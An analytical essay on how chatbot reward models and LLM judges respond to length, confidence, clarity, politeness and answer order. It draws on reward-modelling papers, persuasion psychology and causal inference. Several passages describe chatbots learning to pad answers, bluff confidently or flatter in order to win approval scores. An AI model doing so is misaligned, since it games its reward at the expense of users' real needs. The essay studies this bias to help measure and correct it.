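# When length, confidence, clarity and politeness are reasons to approve an answer, and when they are framing

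## Approval, reasons, framing and the counterfactual test

Approval is a favourable judgment of an answer, and the companies that build chatbots use it to train them. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, and a model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a large model that had to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model also trained on approval gave the name, added Bush's dates in office and stopped.

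People approve of an answer partly because it is right and useful, and partly because it is long, sounds confident, reads easily or is polite. The programs that developers build to stand in for people do the same. Length, confidence, clarity and politeness can each make an answer better or just make it look better. The practical question is whether a test can distinguish the two, or whether somebody has to judge every feature afresh on every occasion.

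### How approval becomes a score

Developers collect approval as ratings or as choices. A rating scores a single answer, for example from 1 to 5 or with a thumbs up or down. In a choice, the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks one, often on a scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An early project at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which leaves no room for a tie. Lambert reports that choices are more common than ratings. The Anthropic project, like others, reduced the responses on its scale to a record of which answer won before training on them. If both answers are wrong, that record means only that one was less bad.

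A model in training writes far more answers than people can read, so developers train a second model to predict what people would choose. This is the reward model. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out one number, the score. The standard way to build one rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that the approver (the person or program giving the approval) picks A is

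$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, three points 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score changes nothing.

Training starts from recorded choices. For each one, the developer's software works out the probability that the reward model gave to the answer that actually won, and charges a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that probability:

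$$\text{penalty} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The penalty is 0.13 for a model that gave the winner an 88% chance and 2.13 for one that gave it a 12% chance. The software then adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, which over many pairs raises the scores of answers like the winners and lowers those of answers like the losers.

The record of a choice contains a question, two answers and which answer won, but not why it won. A rater may have picked the longer answer because it supplied a missing step or because it looked like more work, and the record would be the same. In both cases, the reward model can lower its penalty by giving points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different scoring rules fit the same choices, however many choices are collected, and that a feature that matters can be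 indistinguishable from one that merely correlates with quality. The chatbot is then trained on the scores and learns to produce whatever earns them.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train many of the best-scoring open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In a separate test, on answers rewritten to differ mainly in whether they used a list, the models under study (four of them reward models trained on that dataset) picked the list in 89.5% of cases. The raters' preference for lists did carry over to the models, but the two figures come from different pairs, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure how much the models exaggerated it. People who judged a sample of the rewritten pairs also mostly agreed with the reward models.

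### A reason and a framing

A reason is a consideration that affects how good an answer is for the person and purpose at hand. Suppose someone asks when George W. Bush left the White House. One answer says January 2008, and a revised version gives the correct date, January 2009. If approval goes up with the correction, the approver has responded to a reason.

Framing is an influence on approval that does not bear on how good the answer is. The order in which two answers appear is one of the plainest examples, because it tells the approver nothing about either answer. Yet language models used as evaluators respond to it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the effect is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. The Bradley-Terry formula would predict this. If order adds one point to an answer's score, the answer's chance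 of being preferred rises from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%.

### The counterfactual test

The two cases suggest a simple test for telling reasons from framing:

1. Pick a feature.
2. Change it while holding the reasons fixed.
3. See whether approval moves.

If approval changes between two versions of an answer that give the same reasons, something other than the reasons caused the change. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues prefer such pairs to counting which features winning answers tend to have, because long answers, for example, may also have more lists and more jargon, and a count alone won't show which of these the approver liked.

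On order the test works very well. Swapping two answers does not alter a letter of either, so the second step is perfect. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, had 21 language models judge pairs of answers in both orders and collected over 410,000 verdicts. They add one term to the Bradley-Terry formula. Write $s_A - s_B$ for the lead that A has on quality as this judge sees it, and $b$ for the bonus that goes to whichever answer comes first. The log-odds of picking A (the logarithm of the chance of A divided by the chance of B) are then

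$$(s_A - s_B) + b \ \text{ when A comes first}, \qquad (s_A - s_B) - b \ \text{ when A comes second.}$$

A judge might pick A 95% of the time when A is first and 27% when A is second. The log-odds are about +3 and −1. Half their sum is 1, which is A's lead on quality, and half their difference is 2, which is the bonus for being first. Without the order effect, this judge would pick A 73% of the time. Averaging the two percentages gives 61%, which is too low, so Cai and colleagues estimate the bonus instead of averaging over the two orders.

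Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, fitted a similar order term to fifteen models and found that its sign differs between them. It was −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat and +1.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Given two equally good answers, DeepSeek-chat would pick the one on top about 8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 81%. These estimates are rough because they rest on five and three sets of thirty answers, respectively. They also cover only models, and Cai and colleagues fit no order term to their human comparisons, so it is unclear how far people have the same weakness.

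### The same test on length

Order is an easy case because everybody agrees beforehand that it is irrelevant, but there is no such agreement about length. Here are three answers to someone who asks how to sleep better. The brief and thorough ones are adapted from a pair in Lambert.

| Answer | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Keep the same bedtime every night, skip caffeine late in the day and make the bedroom dark and quiet. | 19 |
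| Thorough | Get up at the same time every day, weekends included, and get some daylight soon after. Have no caffeine after lunch and little alcohol. Dim the lights for the last hour, and keep the bedroom cool, dark and quiet. If you can't fall asleep, get up and do something quiet until you feel sleepy. If the trouble lasts for weeks, see a doctor. | 63 |
| Padded | Sleep matters to all of us, and many people find that theirs could be better. There are a number of things worth thinking about here. It can help to keep the same bedtime every night. It can also help to skip caffeine late in the day. Finally, do make the bedroom dark and quiet, since a good night's sleep really is so important. | 63 |

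Suppose an approver scores the brief answer at 1 and both of the others at 2. If the tester rules that length is irrelevant, the extra point is framing, and the tester has to take it off both longer answers. The thorough answer then gets no credit for the daylight, the alcohol or the doctor, because including them made it longer. If the tester rules that length is relevant, the point stays, and the padded answer beats the brief one even though it tells the reader nothing more. Both longer answers have 63 words, so no ruling about length alone can separate them.

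A defender of the test can correctly reply that comparing the brief answer with the thorough one breaks the second step, because the advice changes along with the length. The brief answer should be compared only with the padded one, and that comparison gives the right result in this example. But to choose the right comparison, a tester must already have sorted the extra words into advice and filler, which is what the test was supposed to do.

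Sorting reasons from framing is also harder than it looks. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length test with a question about the benefits of exercise. The base answer is one plain sentence on the heart, muscles and stress. The lengthened version is supposed to show verbosity, and a lot of it is filler, but it also recommends at least half an hour a day, gives jogging and cycling as examples and mentions the hormone cortisol. Somebody who wanted to know how much exercise to take would have good reason to choose it. Padding that wins approval also tends to resemble substance. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini marked down obvious filler, but picked the more elaborate of two answers with equal content every time.

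More data would not settle the matter, and Xu and colleagues prove why. Let $\theta$ stand for an answer's quality, $x$ for its length (in their experiments, whether it has been elaborated) and $c$ for the points that the approver gives per unit of length. Leaving order aside, the log-odds of picking A over B are

$$(\theta_A + c\,x_A) - (\theta_B + c\,x_B).$$

For any number $\delta$, adding $\delta x$ to each answer's quality and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves every prediction unchanged. If the thorough answer beats the brief one 88% of the time, its lead is two points, which could both come from quality, both from length, or one from each. Order doesn't have this problem, because the same answer can appear in either place, whereas its length is the same in every comparison. On 48 sets of verdicts from real models, Xu and colleagues found that the comparisons held no information about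 how much of the lead came from quality and how much from length, and neither did sets with 26 times as many comparisons.

They do get an estimate by writing the same content in a terse and a wordy version and assuming that both are equally good. That assumption is safe for their materials because they wrote the extra clauses to be empty. In other cases, people disagree about whether the two versions are equally good.

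Two of their other results show what happens without a sound one. LLMBar is a collection of answer pairs with human verdicts, and in some of its subsets the worse answer has surface appeal. On one such subset, GPT-4o-mini picked the longer answer 40% of the time, while humans preferred the longer one in only 13% of pairs. Correcting for length and formatting raised its agreement with the humans from 58% to 86%. SummEval is a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, and its longer summaries tend to be better. Correcting for length there lowered the share of the best summaries that the ranking found from 52% to 43%.

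The two corrections should be read differently because they set the weight given to length in different ways. The LLMBar correction learned the weight from the human verdicts, and on ordinary pairs, where length was a fair guide, it barely lowered agreement (from 94% to 93%). The SummEval correction assumed that length has nothing to do with quality. In both cases, the weight came from something other than the comparisons themselves. Lamparth and colleagues, who formally sort features into those that matter and those that don't, concede that length fits badly into such a sorting because it carries the effects of several things at once.

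The other three features raise the same difficulty. A confident tone is useful information when the evidence is strong, so ignoring it loses information, but rewarding it also rewards bluffing. Clear writing helps a reader use and check an answer, but it can also make a false claim easier to believe. Kindness to someone panicking about tomorrow's presentation is part of the help, but kindness about a hopeless business plan may hide the verdict its author needs to hear.

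### Ad hoc rulings

One solution is to rule on each feature as it comes up. Such a ruling is ad hoc if somebody makes it after seeing the test result and has no principle that would settle the next case. Corrections for length in automatic chatbot rankings look much like this. Models that tend to write long answers did so well that at least two rankings, AlpacaEval and WildBench, now correct for length, as Lambert describes. The correction may well be right for those rankings, but it gives no guidance on bullet points or a warm opening line, or on whether length should count in a summary.

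The ruling that order is framing is different because it rests on the principle that an answer's place on the page is not a property of the answer. The same principle covers whether an answer is on the left or right of the screen and whether it is labeled A or B, and it can be applied before anyone runs a test. No principle this simple settles whether length is a reason or framing. A tester who waits for the result before deciding can always call the influences he likes reasons and the ones he dislikes framing, so no result could count against him.

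## How a feature can be a reason in one case and framing in another

Length, confidence, clarity and politeness can each relate to an answer's quality in more than one way, and sometimes don't relate to it at all. To tell whether one of these features was a reason to approve an answer, a tester has to find out how it related to that answer's quality.

### Three roles, or none

A feature has a constitutive role when it is part of what makes the answer good. Suppose someone needs a biography for a conference form that cuts off everything after 50 words. A 48-word version is better than an 80-word one simply because it fits, however well the longer one reads.

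A feature plays an evidential role when it is a sign that an answer is good but isn't part of what makes it good. For example, a user might ask whether two medicines are safe together and get a flat no. If the chatbot is this confident only when the evidence is strong, its tone is evidence that the answer is correct. But the tone doesn't make the answer correct, and a user who looks up the two medicines no longer needs it.

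A feature plays an enabling role when it helps the reader judge the answer. A proof in numbered steps is easier to check than the same proof in one dense paragraph. This clarity should make the reader more likely to approve a correct proof and less likely to approve a faulty one, because any mistake is easier to find.

Finally, a feature may have no role. Someone asks how many kilometers there are in 30 miles, and the chatbot praises the question before giving the answer, about 48. If the praise raises approval, its influence is framing. The same user may then ask for a note to a neighbor whose dog has died. Politeness now has a constitutive role, because a cold note would be a bad one.

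One feature can have several roles at once. Numbered steps help a student check a proof, and they may also help him learn from it, which is why he asked for the proof.

### Length as evidence

The evidential role is the easiest to put in numbers. Suppose that half of the answers to some kind of question are thorough, and that 80% of the thorough answers are long, against 40% of the others. Out of 100 answers, 40 are then both thorough and long, and 20 are long without being thorough. The chance that a long answer is thorough is

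$$P(\text{thorough} \mid \text{long}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Only 10 of the 40 short answers are thorough. An approver who has no time to read has good reason to pick the long answer.

Now suppose that the writers of the weaker answers start padding, until 80% of those are long too. There are now 40 long answers of each kind, so a long answer is thorough with probability 1/2, the same as an answer picked at random. Length is no longer evidence of thoroughness, so an approver who keeps picking long answers is now responding to framing, even though neither she nor the thorough answers have changed. If the padding spreads to 90% of the weaker answers, the probability falls to 47%, and length counts slightly against an answer. Training a chatbot on approval can have this effect, because it rewards length whether or not the answer is thorough.

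These numbers apply to an approver who has not checked the content. Once she has read an answer and knows it is thorough, its length gives her no further evidence of thoroughness. Statisticians say the content screens off the length. If she gives the answer credit for being thorough and then adds a point because long answers tend to be thorough, she counts thoroughness twice.

Few checks are perfect, though. Suppose that a quick read passes 90% of thorough answers and 10% of the others, and that its mistakes don't depend on length. Before the padding began, 95% of the long answers that passed would be thorough, compared with 75% of the short ones. The read therefore narrows the gap between long and short answers from 42 percentage points to 20. A read that is right 99% of the time narrows it to about 2 points, so an expert has much less reason to rely on length than somebody who cannot follow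 the subject.

Screening off a feature only stops it from counting as evidence. An 80-word biography that is too long for the form is still too long after an approver has checked every fact in it.

### Whether length is ever the real reason

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks all reasons can shift the way length does here. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) he defends holism about reasons, the view that a consideration can count for something in one case, against it in another and not at all in a third, depending on what else is true. In one of his examples, something looks red, which is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue.

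Length seems to be a reason in some cases and framing in others. Extra length counts in favor of a guide to sleeping better when the added words contain advice, but against instructions for someone whose kitchen is on fire. Length is framing, and gives no reason either way, when the approver has checked the content, has plenty of time and was given no word limit.

Atomists, who hold that a genuine reason counts the same way wherever it occurs, have a good reply. They would say the reason to prefer the thorough sleep guide was its advice on daylight and alcohol, and the reason to reject the padded one was that it wasted the reader's time. Those reasons count the same way in every answer, and length only accompanies them. If the atomist is right, a tester could list the underlying reasons once, hold them fixed in every test and call everything else framing.

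The holist can make the same argument about the atomist's list. If someone stuck on a crossword asks for a hint, an answer that gives the full solution is worse because it contains more information, even though all of it is correct. So information can also count against an answer. The atomist can then fall back on a more general reason, such as that an answer gives the person what they need. That plausibly always counts in an answer's favor, but it is close to a definition of a good answer, and a tester who could measure it directly would hardly need a counterfactual test.

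Replacing length with information, as the atomist does, only partly helps testers. Information is a steadier guide than length, so a rule about it needs fewer exceptions. But the properties a tester can easily count, such as facts or steps, still make an answer better for some requests and worse for others, and the one property whose effect never changes direction is too general to count. Neither side's argument supports a fixed bonus or penalty for length.

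### Validity and weight

How good a feature is as evidence and how much an approver relies on it are separate questions. The psychologist Egon Brunswik built this distinction into his lens model. People often can't observe the property they care about, so they judge it through cues, as if through a lens. The model separates a cue's validity, which is how well it predicts the property in a given setting, from its weight, which is how far it moves the person's judgment. A banana's color has high validity for ripeness, and the sticker on its skin has almost none, but a shopper could give weight to either.

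In the example of the long answers, one simple measure of length's validity is how much more likely a long answer is to be thorough than a short one. The gap is 42 points before the padding (67% against 25%) and zero after it. An approver who learned to trust length before the padding and still trusts it afterward gives it more weight than its validity supports. When a feature matters only as evidence, that excess weight is the framing. An approver who ignored length before the padding, without reading the answers, would make the opposite mistake and throw evidence away.

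Brunswik's definition allows for several cues at once. A statistician predicts the property from all of them together, and each cue's validity is how much the prediction changes when only that cue changes. If accurately checked thoroughness is one of the cues, the validity of length drops to zero. This is screening off again, in the form of a regression. Validity also depends on the setting. The same school grades and test scores would predict first-year results to different degrees at a highly selective university and at a college that takes nearly everybody, so an admissions officer from one might do badly at the other.

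For this reason Brunswik was wary of experiments that separate cues which normally occur together. A counterfactual pair separates them when it adds length without content. Suppose an approver who hasn't checked the content prefers the padded sleep answer to the brief one. She is wrong about this pair, but she may be using a rule that serves her well on ordinary answers. The test measures how much weight she gives to length. To call that weight excessive, the tester also needs to know how valid a cue length is, which depends on how often long answers are thorough in the setting where the approver works.

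### Arguments and cues

Experiments on persuasion suggest when people rely on cues. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a new policy. They also varied whether the arguments were strong or weak, and whether the policy would affect the students personally. Students who would not be affected agreed more after reading nine arguments than three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who would be affected also agreed more after nine strong arguments than after three, but they agreed less after nine weak arguments than after three weak ones.

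Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, connect this result to length, since people who judge by such a rule of thumb should find long messages more persuasive than short ones. The students with nothing at stake apparently treated the number of arguments as a sign of a good case, while the others looked at the arguments themselves, and the extra weak ones counted against the policy. A paid rater comparing answers to strangers' questions has little personally at stake, so he may be closer to the first group, although he is also paid to be attentive.

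*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) builds a general theory around such results. It distinguishes two routes by which a message changes minds. On the central route, people think carefully about the arguments, which the theory calls elaboration. On the peripheral route, they rely on something simpler, such as the speaker's attractiveness or the number of arguments. The route depends on whether they are willing and able to think the matter through. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam, one who knows the material and one who doesn't and so falls back on rules such as "a" is seldom the correct answer. The theory also predicts that opinions formed on the central route last longer and have more effect on behavior.

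The theory's third postulate is that the same variable can serve as an argument, serve as a cue, or change how closely people examine the arguments. An attractive person in an advertisement for a beauty product may simply make viewers feel well disposed towards it, in which case her looks are a cue. To a viewer who is thinking carefully, her looks may be an argument, because the product might have contributed to them. They may also have an enabling role, by leading a viewer to examine the arguments more closely. Puckett, Petty, Cacioppo and Fisher (1983) found that an attractive source raised agreement when the arguments were strong and lowered it when they were weak, which is the pattern to expect from a feature with an enabling role.

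The theory's three functions resemble the three roles, but they describe how a variable influences people and leave open whether it should. Petty and Cacioppo define an argument as information that bears on a person's subjective view of the merits. A person can think carefully about a feature that has nothing to do with quality, or rely with little thought on a cue that is nearly always right.

### The single-route reply

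Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that cues and arguments are both evidence and that people reason from both in the same way, so there is one route to persuasion, not two. Suppose an environmental scientist argues that freon should be banned because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener may reason that anything that destroys the ozone layer should be banned and that freon destroys it, so freon should be banned. Another may reason that experts' opinions are valid and that the speaker is an expert, so her opinion on freon is valid. Only the second listener uses what Petty and Cacioppo would call a cue, but both apply a general belief to a particular fact. Kruglanski (2020), in *Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change*, analyzes the use of numerous arguments as a cue in the same way.

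Dozens of experiments seemed to contradict Kruglanski and Thompson. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, for example, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied the strength of the arguments and the expertise of their source. Argument strength mattered more to students affected by the issue than to other students, and expertise mattered less. Kruglanski and Thompson object that the experiment also made the cue, the source's expertise, much easier to use than the arguments, because the description of the source was short and came first, while the arguments were long and came afterwards. They reviewed thirteen prominent studies and judged the cue easier to process in all of them.

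Students at the University of Maryland read about a plan for a compulsory final exam, either at their own university and others nearby or at universities in the Midwest. To make the cue long, the researchers then gave them a one-page résumé of the plan's supporter, which presented him either as an expert on university curricula or as a specialist in physical education for schoolchildren. Everyone read the same letter from him, which made six arguments, and gave an opinion on a scale from −4 to 4.

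| Student's situation | Supporter is not an expert | Supporter is an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Exam planned elsewhere | −0.01 | −0.54 |
| Exam planned at own university | −0.95 | 0.22 |

The supporter's expertise made a reliable difference only to students whom the plan would affect. This is the reverse of the 1981 result for expertise, as one would expect if people with more at stake work harder on whatever is difficult to process. In a second experiment, all the students had something at stake, but half had to remember a nine-digit number while they read. Expertise raised the average opinion from −0.74 to 0.71 among students who had no number to remember, but had no reliable effect on the others. A third experiment added a description of the supporter that was only about fifty words long, and remembering the number interfered with the use of expertise only when students read the longer description.

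These experiments are good evidence that the earlier ones didn't separate the kind of information from the effort needed to use it, but they don't settle how many routes to persuasion there are. *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* (1999) is Kruglanski and Thompson's reply to fifteen commentaries on their article, and *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion*, a later comparison of the two theories, favors two routes.

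For judging approval, the general belief behind a cue matters more than the number of routes to persuasion. An approver who relies on length believes something like "long answers are usually thorough". Kruglanski and Thompson treat the relevance of evidence as subjective, so on their account she reasons from length as she would from an argument, whether or not her belief is true. But length is evidence only if that belief is true, and otherwise it is framing. The belief is true of the answers before the padding and false of those after it, even though her reasoning can be the same in both settings.

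### When the choice of words is information

Psychologists use the term "framing effect" when two descriptions of the same thing lead to different choices. People rate ground beef labeled "75% lean" more highly than ground beef labeled "25% fat", and they are more willing to accept a medical treatment described as having 80% survival than one described as having 20% mortality. Because the two descriptions in each pair are logically equivalent, the usual conclusion has been that people are irrational.

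Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that this conclusion needs a stronger kind of equivalence, because a speaker's choice of description may itself be informative. They call two descriptions information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. This standard resembles the philosopher John Broome's rule that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other.

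The proof works like the calculation about long answers. Let $C$ be some fact that matters to the listener, and suppose that speakers are more likely to use description $A$ instead of $B$ when $C$ is true:

$$P(\text{“}A\text{”} \mid C) > P(\text{“}A\text{”} \mid \text{not } C).$$

It follows that $C$ is more probable after the listener hears $A$ than after she hears $B$:

$$P(C \mid \text{“}A\text{”}) > P(C \mid \text{“}B\text{”}).$$

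In one of the 2006 experiments that Sher and McKenzie recount in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, people tended to describe die rolls by the color that had come up more often than expected. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some dice had one black side and five white, and others had five black and one white. When each color came up three times, 83% of those with mostly white dice described the result by the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those with mostly black dice. A listener who initially thought both kinds of dice equally likely, and then heard "black came up three times out of six", could therefore put the chance that the die was mostly white at 70%.

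Listeners treat a speaker's choice of words as a clue to what came before or what is normal. In one experiment, participants started with a full glass and an empty one, poured water between them, and were then asked to hand over either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Those asked for a half-empty cup chose the glass that had started out full more often than those asked for a half-full cup. Similarly, a doctor who mentions 20% mortality may be hinting that mortality is unusually high, so a patient who doesn't know the normal rate has some reason to hesitate.

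This doesn't make every framing effect rational. Leong (2017) describes two rival explanations. "Lean" may have more pleasant associations than "fat", or it may lead people to think of the favorable evidence first. Neither has anything to do with the quality of the beef. The experiments with dice and cups show that wording can carry information and that people are sensitive to it, but they don't show that this information fully explains any particular preference.

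Features that can be either a reason or framing make counterfactual pairs harder to construct. Suppose two answers state identical facts, but one says that a treatment works for eight patients in ten and the other that it fails for two in ten. Whether both give the reader the same reasons to approve depends on how the chatbot comes to use one wording or the other, and on whether the reader can tell how that happens. Even the order of two answers would be informative if someone had put the better one first, but it carries no information in a test that shows every pair in both orders.

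Information of this kind also disappears when the speaker can gain by misleading the listener. Leong (2018) compared the usual cooperative setting with one in which speaker and listener competed. In competition, speakers no longer chose their descriptions according to what was higher or lower than expected, and listeners no longer drew different conclusions from different descriptions.

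## What the counterfactual test holds fixed

"Change one feature and hold the rest fixed" describes more than one test. It is hard to lengthen an answer without changing what it covers, so a tester has to decide whether to hold coverage fixed too. The measured effect of length depends on that decision, and can even change sign.

### Three answers and one approver

Suppose a user asks how to prepare for a job interview and needs to know five points. One approver adds 2 to an answer's score for each of these points it includes and 1 for each hundred words. The score is $S(l, p) = 2p + l$, where $p$ is the number of needed points included and $l$ is the length in hundreds of words.

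| Answer | Needed points | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 200 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 400 | 14 |
| C | 3 (the same as A) | 400 | 10 |

A tester who asks the chatbot for a longer answer, and lets the content change as it will, compares A with B. The gain of 6 is the **total effect** of length, which includes everything that follows from the change. If $p(l)$ is the number of points the chatbot makes in $l$ hundred words, the total effect of going from $l$ to $l'$ is

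$$S(l', p(l')) - S(l, p(l)) = 14 - 8 = 6.$$

A tester who is interested in length alone compares A with C. This gives the **controlled direct effect**, for which the tester sets the number of points and keeps it there:

$$S(l', p) - S(l, p) = 10 - 8 = 2.$$

A **path-specific effect** is the part of an influence that travels along a chosen route. Here the route runs from length to points to approval. To measure it, the tester gives the answer the points it would have made at 400 words but keeps it at 200 words. This fourth answer, D, would score 12:

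$$S(l, p(l')) - S(l, p(l)) = 12 - 8 = 4.$$

The direct effect of 2 and the effect of 4 through points add up to the total of 6 because this approver gives the same credit for a point at any length. Real approvers may not. Suppose D is so compressed that the approver can barely follow it and scores it 9 instead of 12. An extra 200 words then add 2 to the score of an answer with three points (from 8 to 10) but 5 to the score of an answer with five (from 9 to 14). The effect of length alone then depends on how many points an answer makes, so a tester who reports it has to say how many the answers made. This can happen whenever length has an enabling role.

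Published tests differ in the same way. The test by Xu and colleagues comes close to measuring a controlled direct effect because the clauses they added were empty. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a longer exercise answer, so their result includes part of the effect that operates through content.

The choice matters most when someone uses the result to correct scores. A tester who has only A and B sees a gain of 6 for 200 words and might subtract 3 for every hundred words. A and B would then tie at 2, giving B no credit for its extra points, and C would fall to −2. Subtracting only the direct effect, 1 for every hundred words, leaves A and C at 6 and B at 10. Lamparth and colleagues note that existing corrections for a single feature remove a statistical association between the feature and the score, not a controlled direct effect. To estimate the direct effect, a developer needs experiments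 or strong assumptions that records of choices can't justify. The AlpacaEval ranking's length correction estimates how often a chatbot would win at equal length, but it doesn't establish whether answers of equal length have equal content.

### Why zero is not always the right target

A second approver takes the reader's time into account. She adds 2 to the score for each needed point and subtracts 0.5 for every hundred words, so A scores 5, B scores 8 and C scores 4.

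| Effect of 200 more words | First approver | Second approver |
|---|---|---|
| Total (A to B) | +6 | +3 |
| Direct (A to C) | +2 | −1 |
| Through points (A to D) | +4 | +4 |

If the test requires a direct effect of zero, both approvers fail. But the second approver has a good reason to prefer A to C, because C gives the same help and takes about a minute longer to read. An approver whose scores showed no direct effect would give both answers a 6, ignoring the wasted minute.

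Length's direct effect on the approver's rating should match its effect on how good the answer is for this user. If each extra hundred words makes the answer half a point worse, the first approver overrates C relative to A by 3 points. Reducing the direct effect on his rating to zero would remove only 2 of those points. The right figure depends on the user. A student who has to hand in at least 400 words has a reason to prefer C to A, and for someone with plenty of time the figure may be close to zero.

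An approver who can't follow the subject may also prefer C to A because she takes length as evidence of content. To check, the tester could tell her that the two answers make the same points and ask again. Her preference for C should disappear if she was using length only as evidence, and if it remains, something else explains it.

### Invariance and accepted routes

Machine learning researchers have a stricter version of the demand for zero effect. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from "stress tests" of programs that make predictions from text. A tester might change the gender of a sentence's subject, for example, and see whether a program that rates the sentence's sentiment changes its output. Let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if some property had the value $z$. A program $f$ is counterfactually invariant to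 that property if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z \text{ and } z'.$$

A reward model is invariant to length only if changing nothing but the length leaves the score of practically every text unchanged. An average effect of zero doesn't show this, because large effects on individual texts can cancel. For example, a reward model that adds a point for length to half of all answers and subtracts one from the other half has an average effect of zero, but it is not invariant to length.

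It is fairly clear what a text should look like after the gender of its subject is changed, but not after its length is changed. The 400-word counterpart of A could be B, in which case an invariant approver has to give the same score to an answer with three points and an answer with five. It could also be C, in which case she has to ignore the reader's time. The formula fits either choice. Veitch and colleagues informally describe a spurious correlation as a dependence on something that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter, so the analyst has to decide what matters before applying their definition.

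Research on discrimination offers a way to block some influences and allow others. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) discusses graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which had admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants. Much of the gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Someone who thinks this part of the gap is acceptable can declare the choice of department a **resolving variable**, meaning one that gender influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Gender is then allowed to influence the decision through the choice of department. If any route from gender to the decision avoids every resolving variable, the decision shows "unresolved discrimination".

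The same idea works for length. If a tester declares the number of needed points a resolving variable, the gain of 4 through points is allowed and only the direct effect has to be zero. This clearly improves on a rule against length itself, because B keeps the credit for its two extra points. The second approver still fails because she deducts a point from C. The tester can fix this by also allowing length to affect approval through reading time.

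Someone has to judge which routes to accept, because the data don't determine it and any approver would pass the test if enough routes were accepted. A critic of Berkeley might reject the choice of department as an excuse because the university chose how many places each department had. For length, almost everyone would accept the route through needed points and reject the route through the impression that the writer worked hard. Reading time is harder to judge. A rater who compares answers all day may mark C down because he wants to finish, even though the user is in no hurry. His scores could be identical to those of an approver who cares about the user's time. A developer might also welcome long answers because they keep people on the site, a route that few users would accept.

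Even with an agreed list of routes, a tester may not be able to tell from data alone which route an influence took. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, after someone has named the resolving variables, data on people's attributes and outcomes can still fit two causal stories, one with unresolved discrimination and one without. The tester generally also needs assumptions about the causes or an experiment.

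### Rewriting an answer twice

Measuring the direct effect of length requires pairs like A and C, which have to be written. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write them, with instructions to make an answer longer or shorter and change nothing else. They wanted to measure how much a reward model's score changes on average when one attribute changes and every other aspect of the answer stays the same.

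When GPT-4o rewrites an answer to change one feature, it often changes others too. One answer about the history of shooting games had hardly any capital letters. GPT-4o tidied it up as well as lengthening it, and its score from a reward model called ArmoRM rose from 0.117 to 0.155. Some of that gain probably came from the tidying, so Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the lengthened answer again, which gave a short, tidy version with a score of 0.147. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a length effect of 0.038. Comparing the two rewrites, which are both tidy, gives 0.007.

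The method works if two assumptions hold. Let $w$ be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, let $z$ stand for everything that the rewriter leaves alone, and let $\xi$ stand for the things it may change by accident, such as spelling. The first assumption is that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that they affect the score separately from everything else, so that the score is $f(w, z) + g(\xi)$. For a short original with side features $\xi_0$, comparing the first rewrite with the original gives

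$$f(1, z) - f(0, z) + g(\xi_1) - g(\xi_0),$$

while comparing it with the second rewrite gives

$$f(1, z) - f(0, z) + g(\xi_1) - g(\xi_2).$$

The last two terms of the second line cancel on average because $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ come from the same rewriter. Those in the first line don't, because $\xi_0$ came from the original writer. Reber and colleagues offer the two assumptions only as proof that the method can work in some situations.

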